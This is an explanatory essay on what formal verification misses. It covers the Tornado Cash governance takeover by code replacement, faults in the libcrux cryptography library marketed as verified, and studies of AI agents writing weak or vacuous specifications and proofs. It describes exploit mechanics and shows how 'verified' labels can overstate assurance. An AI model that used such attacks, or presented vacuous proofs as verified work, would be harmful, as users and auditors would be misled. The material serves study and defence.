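Copying an accepted proposal also had a precedent. According to *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024), an attacker at the DAO YAM reused an earlier proposal's description in July 2022 for code that transferred ownership of the governance contract to the attacker. $3.1 million was at stake.

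### False votes, real tokens

Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* reports that the security researcher samczsun put the attacker's votes at 1.2 million, against about 700,000 legitimate ones. The 100 balances in the reconstruction add up to 1 million, but the attacker had a majority by either count.

The governance contract also treated the false balances as deposits, so the attacker could withdraw real TORN that other holders had locked. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) cites an analyst at the data firm Nansen, who counted 483,000 stolen TORN. The attacker swapped most of them for 485 ether, worth $890,000, and had 39,000 TORN left.

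Other totals differ, partly because people counted on different days. Rekt reported a profit of 430 ether, about $750,000, while the attacker was still selling. Fortune (2023) put the loss at more than $1 million and cited CertiK's co-founder Ronghui Gu, who had traced 572 ether that the attacker sent through Tornado Cash. The reconstruction lists a loss of $2.7 million, presumably using TORN's price before the attack.

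The Block also wrote that the attacker passed further proposals to access the tokens. That is unlikely, because a vote took five days, and The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023) reported a day after the takeover that the attacker had already withdrawn tokens and sold many of them.

The attacker could have done more damage by changing the router, a contract that passes on deposits and withdrawals, to divert users' money. The roughly $275 million already in the main pools was safe because governance couldn't change their code. OpenZeppelin (2023) lists the $275 million as "funds at risk", but its source, an article by Rekt, says the attacker couldn't drain those pools.

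On 21 May the attacker submitted another proposal, number 21, to set the false balances back to zero. It passed on 26 May with 517,000 votes in favour and none against. According to Unchained, the attacker had voted for it too. Blockworks had already counted just over 517,000 votes on 22 May, so hardly anyone can have voted in the last four days. One community member said they didn't have a choice. The unanimous result is therefore weak evidence of what the other holders thought.

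The proposal reversed the attacker's changes and gave control back to the holders, according to ForkLog. The reconstruction has no record of any money being returned. Nobody knows why the attacker gave up control, though some people suspected a ploy to raise the price of the remaining TORN.

### What a proof about the submitted code would have shown

Suppose someone had tried to prove, before the vote, that the proposal did only what its description promised. As a Hoare triple, the specification might have been:

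{the reviewed code is at the proposal's address} execute(20) {the cheating relayers have paid the penalty, and nothing else in the governance contract has changed}

The proof might well have succeeded, since the reviewed code largely followed a proposal that voters had already accepted. But it would have depended on the precondition, which was true during the vote but false when the proposal was executed. sVote's security proof had a similar weakness, because it assumed that nobody held a secret that the servers had just created.

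The missing requirement was that the code at the proposal's address stay the same until execution, which `emergencyStop` violates with a single call. Checking every entry point, which exposed `migrate` in Alice's vault, would not have been enough either. `emergencyStop` doesn't touch any votes or balances, so it would have passed a rule that no function of the proposal makes an undisclosed change to the governance contract.

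A simulation has the same limit if it runs too early. *Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for mismatches between a proposal's description and what its code does. The tool copies the state of the blockchain as it was just after submission. On the copy, it casts votes from the DAO's past voters, moves the clock forward and executes the proposal. A language model then looks for a passage in the description that justifies each action. In tests, the tool found 98.3% of the mismatches, and 81.7% of its warnings were correct.

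Cai and colleagues analysed more than 10,000 executed proposals and identified 69 with clear malicious intent. One, at a project called Pepe Cash, was described as a transfer of about 4 trillion tokens to a marketing wallet, but its code sent about 12.6 trillion to an address the proposer controlled. The submitted code already contained that transfer, so a simulation during the vote could have exposed it.

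A simulation of the Tornado Cash proposal at submission would have run the harmless code. Cai and colleagues define a simulated result as reproducible only under the same on-chain state, and the attacker changed that state after the vote by replacing the code. To catch the change, someone would have had to run the simulation again between the replacement and the execution.

### Checking the code again before it runs

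The reconstruction recommends that governance contracts themselves check that the code they are about to run is the code that people voted on. A simple version would store a hash, a short fingerprint of the code, when the author submits the proposal:

```
propose(target):
    approved[id] = hash(code at target)

execute(id):
    require proposal id has passed
    require hash(code at target) == approved[id]
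    run the code at target
```

After the replacement, the two hashes would have differed and the execution would have failed. With this check, a verifier could also prove once, for all future proposals, that `execute` only runs code that was at the address at submission. Voters would still have to judge what that code does.

The check covers only the code at one address, though. If the approved code looks up the location of its instructions in a second contract, and the author can change that location, the proposal's effect can change while the hash stays the same. A complete check has to follow every such call and establish that nobody can replace the code it leads to.

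Most of the advice after the attack was for voters. *tornado cash goveranance takeover* (2023) reports that samczsun warned people who rely on published source code to make sure the contract can't self-destruct. That is a good test for the trick used here, and a text search for one word would have found the function. But such a search would miss the second-contract route.

Composable Security's *Understanding the Tornado Cash governance attack* suggests having outsiders audit proposals and rewarding people who report suspicious ones. Gu told Fortune that audits were necessary but not yet common, and acknowledged that auditing every proposal would be slow and expensive.

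### Ethereum's change to self-destruct

Ethereum's Dencun upgrade of March 2024 largely closed the route the attacker had used. EIPs Fun's *SELFDESTRUCT only in same transaction* summarises the upgrade's relevant rule change, EIP-6780. `selfdestruct` now deletes a contract only if the same transaction created it. Otherwise, it sends the contract's ether to a chosen address and leaves the code and data in place.

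Under this rule, `emergencyStop` would not have helped the attacker. Voters needed to see the proposal for five days, so the attacker could not have created and destroyed it in one transaction. The deployer would also have kept its code and counter. An attacker can still create and destroy a contract within one transaction and reuse the address later, but voters would find no code there to review in the meantime.

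The change was under discussion before the attack could have influenced it. Dedaub's *Removal of SELFDESTRUCT* (2023), an impact study for the Ethereum Foundation, is dated three days after the takeover. Buterin (2024), Ethereum's co-founder, presents EIP-6780 as part of an effort to simplify the system.

The change caused problems for developers who had openly replaced code in this way. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) describes such "metamorphic" contracts as one of several upgrade methods, whose drawback is that each upgrade wipes the stored data. A participant in the discussion thread *EIP-6780* warned that making these contracts final could freeze the assets in them. Another developer in the thread, whose contracts were not upgradeable but depended on the old behaviour, complained that the change would lock users' funds and push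 projects towards centralised, upgradeable designs.

Other blockchains that run Ethereum-style contracts have to adopt the restriction separately, so a contract that is safe from replacement on one chain may be replaceable on another. BNB Chain's version is *BEP 344*. TRON's software already included the restriction when yanghang8612's *Proposal* asked for a vote to switch it on.

### Contracts that anyone can see are upgradeable

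*BEP 344* recommends proxy contracts for developers who need upgrades. A proxy keeps a fixed address and holds the data, but uses `delegatecall` to run the code of a second contract, called the logic contract. An administrator or a governance vote can point the proxy to a different logic contract. EIP-6780 does not restrict this, because the upgrade doesn't delete any contract. A hash of the proxy's own code also stays the same through every upgrade.

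A proof about a proxy's current logic therefore holds only until the next upgrade. For a guarantee to last beyond that, the specification must also include who can replace the logic, how much notice they must give, and which properties every replacement must keep. A prover can check the first two as rules about the proxy, but the third requires a new proof for each version.

Nova, a smaller Tornado Cash pool on another blockchain, was openly upgradeable, and governance could replace its code after a seven-day delay. Blockworks reported that Nova held about 500 ether, worth roughly $900,000, during the takeover, and that its users had a week to withdraw their funds. The two-day delay on Proposal 20 gave less protection, because people who had read the proposal's code during the vote had no reason to think the code would change.

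Committing to exact code before a vote does not help if nobody reads the code properly. L2BEAT's *Tornado Cash* reports that malicious updates to the service's website have also passed governance votes. Voters approved a hash of the website's files, so nobody could swap the files afterwards, but the files already contained the harmful code.

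## libcrux, 2026: a library labelled verified, and the parts that were not

libcrux is a cryptographic library that its developer, Cryspen, advertised as formally verified. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, in *Verification Theatre* (2026), lists 13 faults in libcrux and in hpke-rs, another Cryspen library. Nine were in code that nobody had proved, and four were in the specifications and proofs. All 13 look like accidents. The dispute is about whether users could tell how much the label "formally verified" covered.

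Kobeissi has a commercial interest in the matter, since he runs Symbolic Software, a cryptography consultancy that released a competitor to hpke-rs in May 2026. Both of his papers on Cryspen's work are preprints. But most of his claims concern code that anyone can read, and Cryspen has fixed several of the faults he reported.

The current version of *Verification Theatre* calls the developer CE Labs. Cryspen launched CE Labs as a spin-off in June 2026 (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026), months after the dispute began.

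### What Cryspen advertised

Both libraries are written in the programming language Rust. hpke-rs implements HPKE, a standard for encrypting messages to someone's public key. libcrux includes ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are US government standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of Kobeissi's paper, lists the messenger Signal, OpenMLS (a library for encrypted group chats) and projects at Google among the libraries' users.

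An older introduction to Cryspen's *libcrux* called it "the formally verified crypto library" and used badges to show how far the verification of each part had progressed. The text that came with *libcrux 0.0.3* described only "most of the code" as verified. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) quotes stronger marketing, including "the highest level of assurance".

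The introduction to Cryspen's *libcrux 0.0.4* used the term "high-assurance" instead of "formally verified". It described the library as a pre-release and included a request to contact the maintainers before using it in production. The package's tagline was still "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library", so readers could learn of these limits only by reading past it.

### Two byte orders in one conversation

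One of the nine faults in unproved code disrupted Signal. Computers split large numbers into bytes and can store either the high byte or the low byte first. With the high byte first, 258 becomes the bytes 1 and 2, because 258 = 1 × 256 + 2. A program that treats the first byte as the low byte reads the same two bytes as 2 × 256 + 1 = 513.

libcrux has separate versions of its code, called backends, for different kinds of processor, and the backends did not handle byte order consistently. This affected an interface used by Signal's post-quantum ratchet, the mechanism that keeps replacing the keys in a conversation. Red Sky Alliance reports that users on several operating systems had decryption failures until a fix arrived.

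Testing each backend alone could easily miss this, because a device that reads its own bytes back in the order it wrote them gets the right number. The missing requirement is that every backend must produce the same bytes as the others for the same input.

### Checks that could never fail

Two other faults in unproved code were safety checks with a limit so high that no value could exceed it.

The first was in hpke-rs. Each encrypted message needs a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. The encryption methods here derive a stream of bits k from the key and the nonce and combine it with the message m by XOR, written ⊕, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. If two messages share a nonce, they share k:

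c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The stream cancels out, so an eavesdropper who knows one message can calculate the other.

hpke-rs made its nonces from a 32-bit counter, which returns to zero after 2³² messages, or about 4.3 billion. The code did check for this, but it compared the counter with a limit that 32 bits cannot reach. In the builds that developers use for testing, Rust stops the program when a counter overflows. In release builds, the counter silently starts again.

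Kobeissi's firm calls the fault critical and says Cryspen's advisory rated it medium. An application sending 1,000 messages a second under one key would need about 50 days to trigger it. Few applications do that, but one that did would lose the secrecy of its messages, so both ratings are defensible.

The second check was in ML-DSA. A signature contains a list of numbers, and the verifier must reject it if any of them is too large. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) gives the figures for the smallest version of ML-DSA:

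- The standard requires every number to be below 131,072 − 78 = 130,994.
- libcrux doubled the first figure, which gave a limit of 262,066.
- The signature format cannot hold a number above 131,072.

libcrux therefore never rejected a signature on this ground. A dishonest signer could produce a signature that libcrux accepted and other software rejected, so two computers could disagree about whether a certificate or a software update was genuine. Cryspen corrected the limit on 4 March 2026 and credited the discoverer.

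Only the public build file showed which parts of the ML-DSA code were verified. It listed 27 modules to verify, mostly arithmetic and encoding, and put the top-level code for signing, checking signatures and generating keys on a separate list of modules to accept without proof.

### A specification with the wrong constant

The four faults in specifications and proofs differ from those in Dexter and Balancer because the code that ran was correct. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes three of the four, all in ML-KEM.

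ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328. To save space, it compresses a number to d bits and later expands it again. Expanding x means calculating 3329x/2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. Computer division of whole numbers rounds down, so the usual trick is to add half the divisor first:

(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹)/2ᵈ, rounded down

Compression divides by 3,329 instead, and half of that, rounded down, is 1,664. The author of the specification used 1,664 in both formulas.

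| Bits | Input | Correct result | Result in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,665 | 2,496 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The post claims that the two formulas disagree on every input for the five sizes that ML-KEM uses. That is true for 1, 4, 5 and 10 bits. At 11 bits, they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0 and 1, but they disagree on the other 640, so the specification is still wrong.

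Because the code used the right formula, an honest attempt to prove that it matched the specification's wrong one should have failed and exposed the mistake. The post argues instead that a completed proof would only have shown that the code matched the wrong formula. The specification had contained the wrong constant since its first version, in August 2024, and the mistake survived because the build did not check the proof linking the specification to the code.

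The second fault was similar. ML-KEM converts polynomials into a form that is faster to multiply, and must convert the product back before adding anything to it. The specification of encryption left out the conversion back in one of the two places that needed it. The Rust code did convert the product back, and a comment beside it described the step correctly.

### Proofs that the build skipped

Cryspen's engineers use Hax to translate Rust code into F*, a language for writing programs and proofs. F* passes the statements to be proved to an SMT solver, much as Certora's prover does. Developers can also tell F* to "admit" a module, which means accepting its statements without proof. This is useful during development, when a slow proof would hold up every build.

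The third fault in ML-KEM was a false lemma, an intermediate statement in a proof. It stated that each result of a function that reads 12-bit numbers (0 to 4095) fits in a single bit. The neighbouring lemmas for 1, 4 and 10 bits were correct, and the author had apparently copied the 1-bit lemma without changing the bound.

F* should have rejected this lemma, but the module was on a list of slow modules that the build admitted by default, and no automated run in the repository changed that setting. The commit that introduced the lemma had the message "remove admit". A comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax", meaning that F* did only a superficial check, while Cryspen's status table listed "yes" under correctness.

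So the table was wrong about this module. A false lemma doesn't change the running program, but people use the table to decide which code still needs other checks.

The fourth fault was in the ML-DSA proofs. To reason about fast instructions on Intel processors, engineers had to define them in F*. One definition was supposed to multiply x by y, but it multiplied x by itself, so 3 × 5 came out as 9. The same file contained unproved rules describing ordinary multiplication, which contradicted the definition.

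Symbolic Software's conclusion that the prover would accept incorrect code goes too far, because the definition was hidden from the solver. While it stayed hidden, proofs could use only the rules, which match what the processor does. A later proof that used both the definition and the rules could have been vacuous, because the two contradict each other. That is a good reason to fix the fault, but nobody has shown that it made a wrong program pass.

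### Five kinds of failure at the boundary

Kobeissi sorts the faults into five types. The table follows Red Sky Alliance's summary, with an example of each.

| Where the fault is | Example |
|---|---|
| Processor-specific code that differs from the model in the proof | A substitute for one ARM instruction corrupted hashes |
| Code that calls proved functions | hpke-rs skipped a check on the shared secret |
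| A specification that lacks a rule some users need | A valid signature could be turned into a second valid one |
| Code that joins proved parts together | An ML-DSA check tested the wrong variable |
| The specification or the proof | ML-KEM's specification used the wrong rounding constant |

Filippo Valsorda reported the first example in November 2025, after the same seed produced different ML-DSA keys on two ARM machines. Some ARM processors have an instruction for SHA-3, a hash function that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. On processors without it, libcrux ran a substitute that passed the wrong arguments. The proofs assumed the operation worked and did not cover the substitute.

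In the second example, an attacker sends a public key chosen to make the shared secret all zeros. The attacker then knows the secret used to derive the session's keys. The HPKE standard requires software to check for an all-zero secret and stop if it finds one.

The third type is closest to Alice's vault. A signature in ECDSA, an older and widely used method, consists of two numbers (r, s). If it is valid, so is (r, n − s), where n is a public constant, and anyone can calculate this second signature without the private key. This doesn't let an attacker sign a new message, and many applications can safely accept either signature. In Bitcoin, however, changing a signature can change a transaction's identifier, so the rules allow only the smaller value of s. A proof that an ECDSA library accepts exactly the signatures that the basic equation allows would be correct, but it would not protect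 an application that treats signatures as unique.

The ML-DSA example concerns hints, which are extra data that the verifier uses to reconstruct a value. The signature stores a running count of hints for each row, and no count may exceed a maximum. libcrux checked the previous row's count instead of the current one, so it never checked the last row's count. If that count was too large, libcrux read other bytes of the signature as hints.

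### How Amazon documents its proofs

Amazon also verifies parts of its cryptographic library. Kobeissi compared the two projects and found the same five types of failure in both, but Amazon managed them better. Red Sky Alliance describes three differences:

- Amazon states that its proofs cover only portions of the library.
- Its systems check the proofs automatically after every code change.
- It keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified and on which platforms.

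The second practice would have exposed the false 12-bit lemma if the automatic run had included slow modules. The third would have made a mismatch between a status table and the build settings less likely if the build had generated the records.

Slides from AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud computing division, describe a file named SOUNDNESS.md with three questions: whether the specifications match the requirements, whether the formal models match the real systems, and whether the proof infrastructure is sound. In libcrux, the wrong rounding constant would have failed the first, the ARM substitute the second, and the skipped proofs the third. The questions are useful only if someone keeps answering them as the code changes. Amazon has far more money for that than a small company like Cryspen, but even a small company can easily add "portions of" to a description of what it has verified.

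### What Hax can lose in translation

F* checks Hax's translation of the Rust code, not the code itself, so running every proof would not settle whether the code is correct. In *Verification Facade*, published in April, Kobeissi (2026) looks for differences between the translation and the code. He uses "verification theatre" for cases where a project claims proofs it has not run, and "verification facade" for proofs that run but cover less than they seem to.

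He describes three classes of gap. The translation can change the meaning of the code, for example by treating arithmetic overflow as a crash when the released program would continue with a wrong number. The F* description of a basic operation may specify only the type of its result. And a developer can add an assumption that F* treats as true without checking it. If the assumption is false, everything proved after it can be vacuous.

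To demonstrate these gaps, Kobeissi wrote five small programs that compile, pass ordinary tests and go through Hax without a warning, even though important security properties are unproved or false. The programs are not further faults in libcrux, but they show how a dishonest developer could publish a successful proof of bad code, particularly by adding a false assumption.

Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* reports that three of the five passed F*'s full check. The other two failed because of an F* limitation unrelated to the planted gaps. The post also acknowledges that Hax gives real guarantees for simple arithmetic and fixed-range loops. Some gaps are easy to close. One needs only a single changed line, and Kobeissi told the maintainers about it before publication. Other gaps result from the stage at which Hax reads the Rust code, and closing them would require a redesign.

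### Cryspen's answer

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, gave the company's view in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), a week after Kobeissi's first post. He wrote that verified libraries still have bugs and need testing and review. In his experience, the bugs appear in unverified parts, such as processor-specific code and the wrappers around proved functions, while large verified components have stayed free of them.

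His main evidence is HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use and that also supplies part of libcrux. It has about 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of unverified support code. In nine years, the team twice found errors in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs. Users more often found bugs in the unverified code. This is a good record, and Kobeissi's own count also has more faults outside the proofs (nine) than inside them (four).

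Bhargavan also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux. Symbolic Software replied by citing the three ML-KEM faults. If "code" means the program that runs, his statement still holds, because the Rust code was correct in all three cases. For the same reason, Kobeissi's word for all 13 faults, "vulnerabilities", is too strong for the four in the specifications and proofs, which could not harm anyone directly.

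Bhargavan wrote that every change to the repository "must reverify all the code" before Cryspen accepts it, but the build settings that Kobeissi's firm found contradict this for the slow modules. In the 2025 slides *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, he also told developers that they "(mostly) don't have to read or understand the proofs" in verified cryptography. That advice is reasonable if the project's maintainers run the proofs and accurately describe what they cover, because few users could check either for themselves.

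### The argument over disclosure

Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) alleges that Cryspen closed four proposed fixes, called the disclosures irresponsible, blocked Symbolic Software's account and then applied the fixes without giving credit. Bhargavan doesn't discuss these accusations in his article, but asks reviewers to work constructively with Cryspen and to be patient while it investigates.

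Kobeissi's firm also complained that Cryspen made no announcement about the ARM fault of November 2025, and that an outside developer had to file the security advisory. Bhargavan conceded little, but said that Cryspen had begun to revise its documentation and was "clarifying" its policies on vulnerability reports and advisories.

Users could still get very different impressions of the same faults afterwards. GitHub's *GHSA 435G FCV3 8J26*, an advisory for libcrux, has a title beginning "Bug-Fixes" and a severity rating that records no impact. In August 2026, VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026) scored what appears to be the same group of faults 8.7 out of 10, because one of them could crash a program. The advisories collected in GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa* are more informative and explain the two incorrect ML-DSA checks in plain terms.

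Another fault in libcrux's ML-DSA code became public in May 2026. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41337 · Crates.Io · Libcrux-Ml-Dsa* (2026) explains that the implementation for Intel's fast instructions could accept an invalid signature if an attacker had also chosen the public key. Version 0.0.9 fixed the fault.

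## Code, specification and proof written by AI agents

By 2026, AI agents (language models that run tools and edit files on their own) could write a program, its specification and its proof with little human help. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated workflow that studies a codebase, writes specifications and proves theorems about it. The workflow produced over 1,200 theorems about three codebases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, reports in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* that ten agents built a small programming language with 52 proved theorems in a weekend, and that he didn't touch any of its roughly 7,400 lines.

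The proof checker is independent of the agent, so it should reject a bad proof. But nothing comparable checks whether the theorem is the right one to prove. At Dexter, separate people wrote the specification and the code, which exposed several disagreements, though not the fatal omission. When one agent writes everything, it can repeat the same misreading in the code, the specification and the tests, so comparing them would not expose it.

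People may also look only at the word "verified" and not at what the theorem covers. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a pipeline of agents that uses existing fuzzing code as the specification for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. The paper warns that "verified" gives false assurance if the theorem covers only one sequence of calls.

### Agent-written security software in Ada/SPARK

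*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes about 78,000 lines of security software, nearly all written by agents. The software includes encryption, post-quantum cryptography and programs for secure network connections. The code is in SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for proof. SPARK's prover, GNATprove, breaks a proof into obligations, individual statements that SMT solvers can check.

An agent, at first OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the tests, specifications and code, then revised them until the checks passed. A human supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code, specifications or proofs. Philipp estimates that this took 20 to 40 times less human effort than verification by hand. The estimate is based on one comparison, in which six hours of supervision replaced about six weeks of a junior developer's work.

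The collection has 49,280 proved obligations. About a tenth of them concern a data structure that a human wrote and specified, so they aren't evidence about agents' specifications. In the rest, GNATprove showed that the hash functions, AES encryption and X25519 key exchange compute the right results according to a mathematical model. For every post-quantum scheme and network protocol, it showed only that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflow or reading outside an array, which can also be true of a program that returns zero for every input.

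Three of the four situations Philipp lists as faults that escaped the proofs fit that description: a wrong encoding, two swapped fields and leaks through timing. In the fourth, the SMT solvers could not prove two difficult obligations, so the agent proved them in Isabelle, a proof assistant. No fault had escaped in that case, because GNATprove had reported both obligations as open.

### Two bits per coefficient

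FrodoKEM is a post-quantum method for agreeing on a secret key. It encodes a short message in a grid of 64 numbers, called coefficients. The larger parameter sets have longer messages, so they must fit more bits into each coefficient, but the agent's routine always used two bits.

| Parameter set | Correct bits per coefficient | Bits in the message | Bits that fit at two per coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
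| FrodoKEM-640 | 2 | 128 | 128 |
| FrodoKEM-976 | 3 | 192 | 128 |
| FrodoKEM-1344 | 4 | 256 | 128 |

The proof obligations covered only run-time errors. Using too few bits doesn't cause one, because the routine never reads past the end of the message and the numbers stay small. GNATprove therefore accepted the code. The code also passed the official test vectors for the smallest set, and only the vectors for the larger sets exposed the fault.

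The missing property was that decoding an encoded message returns the original:

decode(encode(m)) = m, for every message m of the length in the standard

The largest set has 2²⁵⁶ possible messages, but 64 coefficients of two bits each can hold only 4⁶⁴ = 2¹²⁸ different values. Some messages must therefore share an encoding, and no decoder can tell them apart. A proof that decoding recovers every message would have failed however the agent wrote the decoder. But the proof could have succeeded if the agent had also specified a message length of 128 bits.

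### Swapped fields and timing

The second fault involved SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The standard derives session keys by hashing several values in order, starting with the shared secret K, then H (a hash that identifies the handshake), then X (a letter that distinguishes one key from another). The agent swapped H and X.

GNATprove accepted the code because nobody had specified the order. The handshake also appeared to work, since it depends on H but not on the derived keys. The first encrypted packet then failed against OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program. Two copies of the agent's program would both have made the same swap, so testing them against each other would not have revealed the error.

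Timing is a different kind of gap, because a proof about results doesn't cover running time. Code that always gives the right answer can still leak a secret if its running time depends on that secret. Philipp tested some of the code with two automated timing tools.

The checks that caught the FrodoKEM and SSH faults used official test vectors and another team's software, neither of which the agent had written. Philipp warns that tests written by the agent could share a mistaken assumption with its code.

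### lean-zip and the archive parser

The round-trip property missing from the FrodoKEM code is the main theorem about lean-zip, a compression library that an AI converted from the C library zlib. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, the AI passed the test suite and "proved the code correct". The theorem says that for any data smaller than 1 GB and any compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

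By itself, this theorem is weaker than "correct" suggests. It would hold even if both functions returned their input unchanged and so compressed nothing. It also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, not files from elsewhere. Other proofs and the tests cover some of what it leaves out. A later version, in slides from Lean (2026), lets the caller choose the size limit.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which a Claude agent attacked the library. The theorems and documentation had been removed so that the agent wouldn't assume there was nothing to find. After almost 106 million fuzzing runs, the agent had found two faults, either of which a 156-byte ZIP file can trigger.

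The first was in lean-zip's archive parser. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and the parser requested that many bytes without checking the size of the file itself. If the recorded size was several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the program ran out of memory and crashed. An attacker could use this to make the program unavailable (denial of service). The module had no specification or theorems.

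The second was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs depend on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, but its arithmetic starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴. If n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, then

24 + n = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which becomes 23

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and allowed a far larger read into them, which can overwrite other data in memory. A fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

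The same unchecked number could trigger both faults in lean-zip. The parser would have failed a specification requiring it never to request more bytes than the file contains. Fixing the parser to meet that specification would have blocked both attacks on lean-zip, but the runtime fault could still have affected other programs.

When bumbledraven (2026) shared the post on Hacker News as *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, the commenter ctmnt objected that neither fault was in proved code and that the title was unjustified. The objection is correct, and the post acknowledges that both faults were outside the proofs. The agent found no memory faults in the application code, which is a strong result for the proofs.

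The post also describes the code under attack, including the ZIP archive handling, as "purely the verified code", but later reports that the archive module had no theorems. As with libcrux, users needed to know which parts of the code were verified.

In 2026, bugs in proof checkers and the tools around them have also let false statements pass as proved. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reports this for Lean. According to the newsletter Computer Things, however, prover bugs are much rarer than the other ways verified code goes wrong.

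### How often models write weak specifications

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 581 programming-contest problems and asked only for specifications. It then ran each specification on examples to check that the specification accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the examples came from contestants trying to break each other's programs.

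In one of their illustrations, the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. Counting from zero, the first 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 is at position 1. A specification that only requires the chosen entry to equal 20 also accepts position 3.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if Agarwal and colleagues had tested only whether specifications accepted everything they should. So for almost a fifth of the problems, its specification accepted everything it should but also something it should have rejected.

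A model given faulty code may also copy the fault into the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* with 1,403 C programs, 903 of them wrong. Three models each wrote a specification from the task description and a program, without being told whether the program was correct. If the specification is faithful, the proof of a wrong program should fail.

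Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. Few of the other specifications let a wrong program pass. Most were invalid, wrong in some other way or too complex to classify. GPT-5.5 wrote 33 that let a wrong program pass, or 3.7% of the 903. Of these, 27 followed the program's faulty behaviour and six were too weak. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini wrote 83 such specifications. The classification relied on automated tests that agreed only moderately with human judgement, and the models ran with their reasoning modes off.

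Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in *Verified but Vacuous*. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in prover. On 164 simple coding tasks, with ten attempts at each, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked things such as whether they finish, but not whether their results were right. A high acceptance rate can therefore be weak evidence that programs are correct. The postconditions were probably missing because the example in the prompt had none either, so the result doesn't measure how well Claude writes specifications when asked for them.

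Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every proved component to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of tasks, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. Possible causes include weak specifications, errors in the tests, and errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust.

### What a correct specification is worth

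*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, mostly bug reports, rather than small exercises. For each issue, AI agents wrote a formal specification, a version of the repaired code in a language that a prover can handle, and a proof. The agents could see the known correct repair.

Proving a whole project would have been infeasible, so the proofs cover only new or changed code. An axiom, which the proof assumes is true, stands in for each unchanged function that this code calls. Ma and colleagues accepted a specification only if the repaired code satisfied it and the buggy original didn't. They also ran mutation tests, in which most of the deliberate faults had to make the proof fail.

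They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to resolve the issues without seeing the repairs. The ranges in the table cover three different provers.

| What Claude had besides the issue and the code | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A prover, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A prover and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

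Writing its own specification didn't help Claude, but receiving a correct one raised the average to 95.1%. Part of that gain came from learning where to make the change. Agents that had seen the answer wrote the correct specifications, so the last row shows how much such a specification helps, but a user may not easily be able to get one.

In a separate test, Claude wrote specifications from the issue and the code, and three AI auditors tried to refute each one. On average, 56% passed. The most common fault, in 42.5% of specifications, was leaving out part of the required behaviour. For instance, a specification may describe only one function when the repair needs changes in two. Specification A had this fault because it covered `withdraw` but not `migrate`.

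An AI auditor also looked for inputs on which Claude's accepted repairs behaved differently from the known correct ones. This check lowered the share of issues that passed from 85.0% to 58.2%, rejecting 134 of the 425 accepted repairs, or about 32%. Ma and colleagues report the rejected share as 26.8% of the repairs that had passed the tests, but 26.8% is the share of all 500 issues.

### Trust points and AI auditors

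Ma and colleagues say their guarantee depends on two assumptions, that the axioms are true of the functions they replace and that the Python repair that runs does the same as the code in the proof. They tested both by running the code on many inputs and having AI auditors look for counterexamples, but proved neither. They also say nothing can guarantee that a specification matches what people meant by an informal request.

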